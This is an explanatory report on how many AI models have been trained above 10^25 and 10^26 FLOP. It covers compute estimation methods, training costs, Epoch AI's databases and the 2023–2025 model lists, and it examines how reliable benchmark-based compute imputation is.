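# Growth in the number of AI models trained above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

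## What is counted: training compute and the two levels

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Two levels have become common markers of scale for large models, 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 FLOP (ten times as much). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to pass the lower level, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). As Kumar and Manning note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on models above 10^25 FLOP, and the United States' AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10^26.

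People count training compute because it correlates with ability. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, models trained with more compute perform better and can do more advanced things. A developer can also calculate training compute before the model exists, unlike a test score.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

FLOP measthe total number of floating-point operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, which are easy to confuse. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers use for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers. Counts can also differ by a factor of two because some sources treat a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation. Epoch AI's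 *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its methods, converts each of these to two FLOP.

Four well-known models are roughly an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) apart in training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, from 2020, and 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM, from 2022. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

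### Two ways to work out the total

One method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token to make a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, another 4. The sum gives the usual rule:

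training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B makes a good test, because Meta published everything the rule needs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the company gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it may well have used the same rule, so the match is stronger evidence for the inputs than for the rule.

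The token figure includes every token the model processes, counting repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens and went through them 164 times, so the Commission uses 10 trillion as the token figure.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of parameters but send each token through only a few. For these models, the parameter count used in the rule should include only the parameters active for a given token. Epoch AI and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that tabulates the compute of small open models, both follow this convention. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, which is below both levels. Using all the parameters would wrongly give 1.2 × 10^26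 FLOP, which is above both.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Developers seldom report the figure, so it is usually a guess, which can be wrong. Another of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the first rule, that total implies about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest figure in *UberWeb*'s table. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or many of those hours were spent on something other than training passes through that model.

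Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of training operations from a model's parameter and token counts when it has them. For the largest commercial models, it often has neither these counts nor the hardware details, so it estimates compute from benchmark scores or second-hand reports.

Neither Epoch AI nor the Commission adjusts its FLOP count for number format. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can fit more FLOP into the same chip-hours, and all of them count in full. The two differ on what they count as training. Epoch AI's total covers pretraining, the long first stage on a large dataset, and it records fine-tuning, the later and usually smaller stages, in a separate column. For models near its legal threshold, the Commission wants the total to include fine-tuning and the compute used to generate any synthetic training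 data that is not public. A model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is above the lower level on either definition, but one that Epoch AI puts at 9 × 10^24 could be above it on the Commission's definition alone.

### What the levels take in chips and money

At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A single chip would need about 790 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at that rate.

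| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Rent at $2.95 per chip-hour | $20 million | $205 million |

The answer moves a fair amount with utilisation. At 50%, a 100-day run to 10^26 needs about 23,000 chips, and at 30% nearly 39,000.

The rental estimate uses the H100 price for 28 November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At those prices, a run to 10^26 FLOP would cost $190 million to $245 million. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it saves money only if it does more than 3.2 times as much useful work per hour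 as an H100.

These sums cover only the final run, not staff, data, failed attempts or preliminary experiments. They also use hourly list prices, whereas a developer who wants 29,000 connected chips will negotiate a contract. Still, the lower figure agrees with Epoch AI's 2025 statement that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Annual and cumulative counts

The annual count is the number of models developers released in one year that are above a given compute level. The cumulative count is the number released up to a given date. If ten models pass 10^25 FLOP in the first year and twenty in the second, the second year's annual count is twenty and the cumulative count is thirty. The cumulative count never falls, because a model stays in it even after its developer withdraws it. It can rise even when releases are slowing, so the annual counts are needed to see whether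 the pace is picking up.

The annual figures are likely to rise too, because the largest training runs have been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, meaning those with the largest training runs at a given date, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it grows tenfold roughly every 17 months.

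Epoch AI split the growth in training compute among the parts of the hardware formula, except utilisation, which it did not estimate separately. Its median estimates are that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, runs used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly. It attributes the gap to missing records, since each figure is based on a different set of models.

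Meanwhile 10^25 stays where it is, and the range of sizes between it and the frontier widens. Suppose that every year developers release ten models within one order of magnitude of that year's largest, ten more in the order of magnitude below, and so on down, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Suppose too that the largest model starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and grows fivefold a year. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

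| Year | Largest model (FLOP) | New above 10^25 | Cumulative above 10^25 | New above 10^26 | Cumulative above 10^26 | New within a factor of ten of the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 14 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 21 | 42 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 28 | 70 | 18 | 33 | 10 |

Developers in this example never release more models than before, but because all the models get bigger, the annual count above 10^25 FLOP still rises by seven every year. Kumar and Manning call this growth superlinear, meaning that each year adds more models above the level than the year before. The right-hand column uses what they call a frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the largest model. In their projections, as in this example, about the same number of models meet that threshold every year.

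The example depends on smaller developers keeping pace. If most of them stopped at 10^24 FLOP, or if nearly all the available compute went into one or two runs, the annual count above 10^25 could stall or drop even while the largest runs kept growing.

### Epoch AI's databases

Nearly all the counts that follow are based on data from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Epoch AI began collecting data on AI models for a study called *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* and has kept adding to it. By 13 June 2026 the collection held 3,545 models, according to *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's guide to which models it includes. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and not every entry has a compute estimate.

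The documentation for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) divides the collection into overlapping sets:

- All models, with no further test.
- Notable models, which meet the criteria below.
- Frontier models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The bar for this set rises over time.
- Large-scale models, which took at least 10^23 FLOP. This bar is fixed, and it is the same figure that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose AI.

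A model is notable if it meets at least one of these tests: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance (normally on a recognised benchmark), historical significance, or a high training cost. A high cost is more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can also add models they judge equally important. The tests were looser when Kumar and Manning took their data, as 1,000 citations were enough and the cost threshold was a flat $1 million. In July 2026, the old citation figure was still on the public page of the Epoch AI database.

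For models above 10^25 FLOP, the cost test matters most. At the rental prices above, such a run costs about $20 million, far over the $1 million floor. It would fail the 1% test only if the most expensive model had cost more than $2 billion. Models may reach that cost soon, since Epoch AI in 2025 put the most advanced ones at hundreds of millions of dollars each, with spending growing 2.4-fold a year. After that, a new model could pass 10^25 FLOP and still be too cheap to qualify as notable on cost. The large-scale set does not have this problem, so it is safer to count from.

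Kumar and Manning worked from the notable set and warn that the way its models are selected lowers their estimates, most of all for models several orders of magnitude below the frontier. The 10^25 FLOP level was close to the frontier in 2023 but is now about 1.7 orders of magnitude below the largest known run, so a count based on the notable set probably misses a larger share of models than it did then.

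Counts also tend to be too low for the most recent period, because Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add less prominent ones.

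## 2023 and 2024: from GPT-4 to about two dozen models above 10^25

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and eight months went by before another model reached 10^25 FLOP. Three did so in November and December 2023. In 2024 developers released another 17 to 20 models above 10^25, depending on the dataset, but none passed 10^26. No 2024 model has a published estimate as high as that of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came out in December 2023.

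### How large GPT-4 was

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from second-hand information about the number of chips and the length of the run. The figures appear to go back to SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (July 2023). SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm that had five analysts at the time, according to the news site Semafor, credited "many sources" for its information. LongPort (2023), an investment news service, relayed on 11 July that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s (the Nvidia chip before the H100) for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation.

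An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With the middle of each range, the hardware formula gives:

25,000 chips × (95 × 86,400) seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The shortest reported run at the lowest utilisation gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the longest at the highest gives 2.4 × 10^25, so GPT-4 is above 10^25 FLOP throughout the reported ranges. With 25,000 chips running for 95 days, utilisation would have to be below 16% for the total to fall under 10^25.

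LongPort also gives a total, 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so this calculation mainly shows that the reported numbers are consistent with each other and doesn't independently confirm them. Epoch AI puts its GPT-4 estimate in its least certain class, "Speculative", for which the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. Taken literally, that would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is only about twice GPT-3's training compute, so the interval is probably much too wide for GPT-4. Epoch AI was still using the 90-to-100-day figure in December 2025, when Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

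The cost estimates help explain the eight-month gap. LongPort estimated that the run cost $63 million, or about $1.10 per chip-hour. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, arrived at $40 million by counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. But they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, or $32,000 per chip including servers and networking. Few companies had a cluster like that in early 2023, or a partner who would lend them one.

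### November and December 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in early November. Based on the model's test scores, Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost the same as GPT-4, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the model from scratch. If GPT-4 Turbo was a post-trained variant (an existing model trained further), only three distinct training runs reached 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

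Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, followed with Inflection-2 on 22 November. Its announcement, *Inflection-2* (2023), is the only one of the four to give a compute figure, about 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s. The company rounded that number, so the true total could be slightly below 10^25. Epoch AI counts it as exactly 10^25, so the model qualifies for a list of models trained with at least that much compute.

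At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s need about 58 days for 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Inflection AI did part of the work in 8-bit, which doubles the chip's peak speed, so the run may have taken little more than a month. The run used a fifth as many chips as GPT-4 for about half the compute. Inflection AI put its model in the same "training compute class" as Google's PaLM 2 Large, from May 2023. PaLM 2 Large is not on Epoch AI's list, but Google may have come close to 10^25 six months before Inflection AI did.

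Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. Epoch AI used the model's test scores and what was known about the hardware to estimate that training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the run cost $30 million, less than GPT-4's, because Google designs its own training chips and pays less for them. The cost per operation was about a third of GPT-4's. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their price, which makes the comparison rough.

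### 2024: eight more developers

The notable-models data includes 4 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023 and 24 by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 also has 4 for 2023 but only 17 new models for 2024, for a total of 21. In both sources, the number of new models per year rose at least fourfold.

Eleven developers had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, eight of them for the first time that year. The table uses the estimates from the mid-2025 list.

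| Developer | First model at or above 10^25 | Released | Estimate (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
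| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Zhipu AI and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) are Chinese, and Mistral AI is French. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is the only developer here outside the technology industry.

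Six language models from January to March 2024 have estimates at or just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while every estimate from May onwards is at least 1.8 × 10^25. Inflection-2.5, from March, is the most marginal. According to Epoch AI, its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25, assuming the model took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperforms. If Inflection-2.5 did take 10^25 FLOP and that was 40% of GPT-4's compute, then GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25, slightly above the range from the leaked figures.

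Models that anyone can download caught up quickly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists Falcon-180B as the largest in April 2024, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia made Nemotron-4 340B available to download in June, and Meta followed in July with Llama 3.1 405B, which took ten times as much compute to train as Falcon-180B.

Epoch AI describes the pace during 2024 as roughly two new models a month. That looks a bit high, since 17 models are 1.4 a month and 20 are 1.7. Releases did not speed up within the year either, since the mid-2025 list has more models from the first half of 2024 than from the second.

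### Why nothing passed 10^26

Fourteen of the 17 models from 2024 have a numerical estimate, and the median is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the same as GPT-4. The two largest, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, are both at 3.8 × 10^25. Many more models reached GPT-4's scale that year, but as far as anyone outside the labs can tell, none was larger than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Patel and Nishball (2024) made a similar observation that June in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, writing that every released model was at roughly GPT-4's level because nobody had managed to put far more compute into a single model.

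The main obstacle was probably cluster size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, and Inflection AI planned to use a cluster of 22,000 chips. The table shows how long clusters of several sizes would take to reach 10^26 FLOP, assuming 34% utilisation for the A100s and 40% for the H100s.

| Cluster | Example | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 A100s | GPT-4 | 14 months |
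| 16,000 H100s | Llama 3.1 405B | 6 months |
| 22,000 H100s | Inflection AI's plan, if all the chips were H100s | 4.4 months |
| 100,000 H100s | The size Patel and Nishball wrote about | 1 month |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest training runs typically last 100 days, based on GPT-4 and later models. It cites competitive pressure to release better models often as a reason to keep runs short. With runs of that length, none of the first three clusters would have been enough. Inflection AI came closest in theory, but its next model was Inflection-2.5.

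Epoch AI had expected models to pass 10^26 FLOP sooner than they did. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the top models would pass it that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually. At that rate compute doubles every six months, so a developer starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would have reached 10^26 around June 2024. By October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) gave the date as 2024 or 2025. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025, about eight months later than fourfold annual growth implied.

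In April 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year, according to Cottier and colleagues. No model released in 2024 has a cost estimate anywhere near that, and Amodei said his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But a run that began in late 2024 would not have produced a public model until 2025, so we can't tell from the 2024 releases whether he was wrong about the spending.

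### How Epoch AI searched for models

To compile its list, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading labs, the top models on benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, where developers publish their models. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies that had enough hardware for training runs of this size: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers in its database more briefly.

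Epoch AI used test scores to screen models from lesser-known developers. It took the lowest score among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra on common tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), and looked into any model that matched or beat it. It also searched Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford. For Chinese models, it used two more rankings, CompassRank and CompassArena, and set a lower threshold, looking into any model that scored above ones trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B.

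A model that met the performance threshold was only a candidate until Epoch AI had estimated its training compute. The estimate matters because training methods improve, and more and more models match the original GPT-4 with far less compute. The search is better at excluding models below 10^25 FLOP than at finding all those above it. If a developer outside the seven companies used 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and produced a model worse than Inflection-2, Epoch AI could easily have missed it.

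Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI assessed them separately, comparing each leading video service with Movie Gen, a Meta model with a reported total just under 10^25 FLOP. It counted OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, without giving a compute figure for either, because users preferred their output and both companies had ample hardware. This assumes that better video from a richer company means more compute, which is plausible but much weaker evidence than a token count.

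Epoch AI concluded that no image model had reached 10^25 FLOP, using Stable Diffusion 3, which took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, as the comparison. It also searched audio, biology and game-playing systems and found none that had reached 10^25.

### The wider count above 10^23

Epoch AI's large-scale set covers more models because it starts at 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues published its first version on 5 April 2024, with 81 confirmed models. They listed another 86 as unconfirmed because the available information suggested that these models might qualify, but the developers had disclosed too little to estimate their training compute.

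Their search was broader than the one for 10^25. On Papers With Code, a site that linked research papers to their software, they examined every model with at least a billion parameters and the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 results. On Hugging Face they searched for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also ran news searches in 15 languages other than English and read the first 100 results for each keyword. The searches in Chinese were among the most productive and turned up many large models that Epoch AI had not known about.

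| Date | Confirmed above 10^23 | Unconfirmed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 April 2024 | 81 | 86 | 167 |
| 22 October 2024 | 127 | 94 | 221 |
| 30 May 2025 | not given | not given | at least 324 |

The October figures come from Epoch AI's update of the dataset, and the last row comes from Epoch AI's 2025 forecast. Epoch AI describes the 324 models in that row as "likely" above the level, so the count probably includes unconfirmed models. The total grew by about 8 models a month over the first interval and 14 over the second. These rates overstate the number of new releases because they include older models that Epoch AI had only just found and added to the database.

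At the end of 2024, perhaps one in ten of the known models above 10^23 FLOP was also above 10^25. Most of the rest were trained with far less compute. Of the 38 downloadable models in the April 2024 data, 86% were between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

After GPT-4, about two dozen models passed 10^25 FLOP in under two years, which is about as quickly as models passed 10^23 FLOP once language models reached that level in 2020. DeepMind had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017 with two systems that played the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but these were outliers, with more than ten times the compute of anything before them. Nobody else did so until 2020, when Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3 arrived. Epoch AI counts five models above 10^23 FLOP by 2020 and 32 by 2022, so the first two dozen took at least four years if the Go systems are included.

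Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data up to 4 September 2026 and labels that year as incomplete. Adding up its country counts would give too high a total, because a model with authors at institutions in two countries counts once for each. Adding up the field counts in Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025) would also give too high a total, because one model can belong to several fields.

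### How the counts for past years have changed

In April 2024 the largest models in Epoch AI's database were GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Rahman and colleagues had no compute estimates for Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were already public, and they gave Sora as another example of a model with too little information. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes all three among its 11 models announced before April 2024.

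The October 2024 update shows a similar gap. Epoch AI wrote that "a few models" probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but at least 17 of the models on the mid-2025 list were out by then. The sentence may have been left over from the page's first version in June, but even then at least 12 were out.

A good part of this rise comes from looser estimation methods, and late discovery can't explain most of it. Epoch AI knew about GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus but had no figures for their compute until it later estimated them from the models' test scores. Six of the 17 are on the list only because of that method, so a stricter analyst could still defend a lower count for 2024.

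The delay before a model enters the database matters more for smaller models, even though Epoch AI runs an automated search every week. In 2024 Rahman and colleagues set up searches in five languages a month, aiming to find any large model in those languages within three months of its release. A small model may also need years to gather enough citations to qualify as notable.

Missing compute figures also lower the count. Epoch AI found 70 notable base models from 2023 but had compute estimates for only 44 of them. The number with estimates has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to gaps in its data, including those caused by developers' growing reluctance to publish training details.

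All these counts use the date of release or announcement, which can be well after training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so the first model above 10^25 FLOP was trained in 2022 but is counted in 2023.

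## Mid-2025: the list of 33 models and how firm it is

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve date from the first half of 2025 and the other 21 from 2023 and 2024. The newest include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Grok 4, which Epoch AI dates to 9 July, is not on the list. Epoch AI was still updating its database in late November 2026, but this list has not changed, so 33 shouldn't be quoted as a current count.

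In April 2025 Kumar and Manning put the number at about 30. They also took their figure from Epoch AI's data, so it isn't independent support for the count of 33.

Only 25 of the 33 have a numerical estimate. Epoch AI also gives each model one of three confidence levels:

| Confidence | Models | With an estimate | Estimate below 2.2 × 10^25 | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-precision | 9 | 9 | 4 | ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Zhipu AI |
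| Low-precision | 14 | 14 | 7 | Anthropic, Aramco, Google, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Zhipu AI |
| Speculative | 10 | 2 | 0 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models. These 19 include all ten models with speculative estimates and none with high-precision estimates, so the estimates are least certain for the three companies with the most models.

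### Estimates from published details and costs

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is one of the best-documented models on the list. It has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also used the hardware method. Nvidia reported that 6,144 H100s took 8 seconds to process a batch of 9.4 million tokens, at 41% utilisation. At that speed the whole run would take 89 days and use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This only weakly confirms the first estimate, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the model's size and the number of tokens processed per second. But the published parameter and token counts are enough to put the model above 10^25 FLOP.

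GLM-4, from Zhipu AI, has the same high-precision label on much weaker evidence. The company said it trained its GLM-4 models on ten trillion tokens, but Epoch AI found no parameter count and used a speculative figure of 200 billion, for which it had seen no source. These two figures give the listed estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With fewer than 167 billion parameters, the model would be below 10^25. Epoch AI itself rates the estimate as accurate to within a factor of ten either way, which is hard to reconcile with "high-precision".

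Two more of the nine are close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Pangu Ultra, from the Chinese company Huawei, is at 1.1 × 10^25, and Inflection-2's developer announced a rounded figure of 1.0 × 10^25. Another of the nine, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI's figure of 5.2 × 10^25 for it is preliminary, but the model would have stayed below 10^25 only if Meta had stopped training in the first fifth of the run.

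Some of the low-precision estimates start from money. Mistral AI reportedly spent less than €20 million on Mistral Large. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the start-up Stability AI, suggested in a social media post that the company had rented H100s at €1.90 an hour. Epoch AI combined the two figures and assumed 30% utilisation:

(€20 million ÷ €1.90) × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s × 0.30 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

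Mistral Large could easily be on either side of 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation puts it below that threshold if Mistral AI spent less than €17.8 million, and at 1.5 × 10^25 if the company spent the full €20 million and achieved 40% utilisation.

There is better evidence for including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which each cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general industry price, and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. A budget of $20 million to $50 million would buy 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP if nearly all of it was spent on the final training run.

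Epoch AI separately calculated a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. This range is much narrower and more believable than the factor of 31 for Epoch's "Speculative" class. If the errors are lognormal (normally distributed on a logarithmic scale), there is roughly a nine-in-ten chance that GPT-4's training compute was above 10^25 FLOP.

### Benchmark imputation

Seven of the low-precision estimates rest mainly on test scores: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also used scores as part of the evidence for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2. The method, benchmark imputation, estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from how well it does on tests. Epoch AI went through these steps:

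1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models whose training compute is known and for those whose compute it wants to estimate.
2. Keep only the known models that are at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning that they score at least as well as a Llama 3 model with the same compute would.
3. For each test, fit a sigmoid to the known models' scores. This is an S-shaped curve that is flat for small models, rises as compute grows, and flattens again near the top score.
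4. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
5. Take the median of these readings over all the tests.

The second step adjusts for better training methods, because a curve fitted to older, less efficient models would overestimate the size of a recent one. Epoch AI thought the models it was estimating were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

A rough version of the calculation for Claude 3 Opus uses only two tests, and straight lines instead of sigmoids. The tests are GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection from mathematics contests. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that scores rise by about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5 for every tenfold increase in compute. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,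 can serve as the reference, with scores from Epoch AI's own tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3 Opus | Points per tenfold compute | Implied compute for Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 51% | 48% | 12 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| MATH Level 5 | 45% | 34% | 17 | 8.6 × 10^24 |

One test puts the model above 10^25 FLOP and the other below. The midpoint, 1.5 × 10^25, is close to Epoch AI's 1.6 × 10^25, but with only two tests the match is partly luck.

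The method is very sensitive to small differences in scores. Claude 3 Opus's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 3 points. Since a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 12 points, a 3-point difference changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8. Using more tests reduces this noise.

Using more benchmarks doesn't make a compute estimate more reliable when a developer improves a model without a new pretraining run. Google released an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, and its score rose from 45% to 58% on GPQA Diamond and from 36% to 67% on MATH Level 5. The estimate depends heavily on which version's scores are used. The same linear calculation gives 1.1 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the February version and at least 1.5 × 10^26 for the September version. Epoch AI lists a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 1.6 × 10^25. Unless Google trained the September version from scratch, most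 of the improvement came from something other than pretraining compute.

Other developers' models show the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of language model ability, while Llama 3.1 405B scores 129. Yet DeepSeek trained its model with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used. Microsoft's Phi-4 also scores higher than the Llama model, with about a fortieth of the compute. Anyone estimating compute from these scores with Llama 3.1 405B as the only reference would put both models above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

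Epoch AI did not use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend on the compute they use while answering as well as on their training. Epoch AI also did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model than the others, because progress in training methods would probably have made the estimate too high.

### How accurate the imputed figures are

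Epoch AI tested the method with leave-one-out cross-validation on models whose compute it knew. It removed one model at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the removed model's compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
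| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

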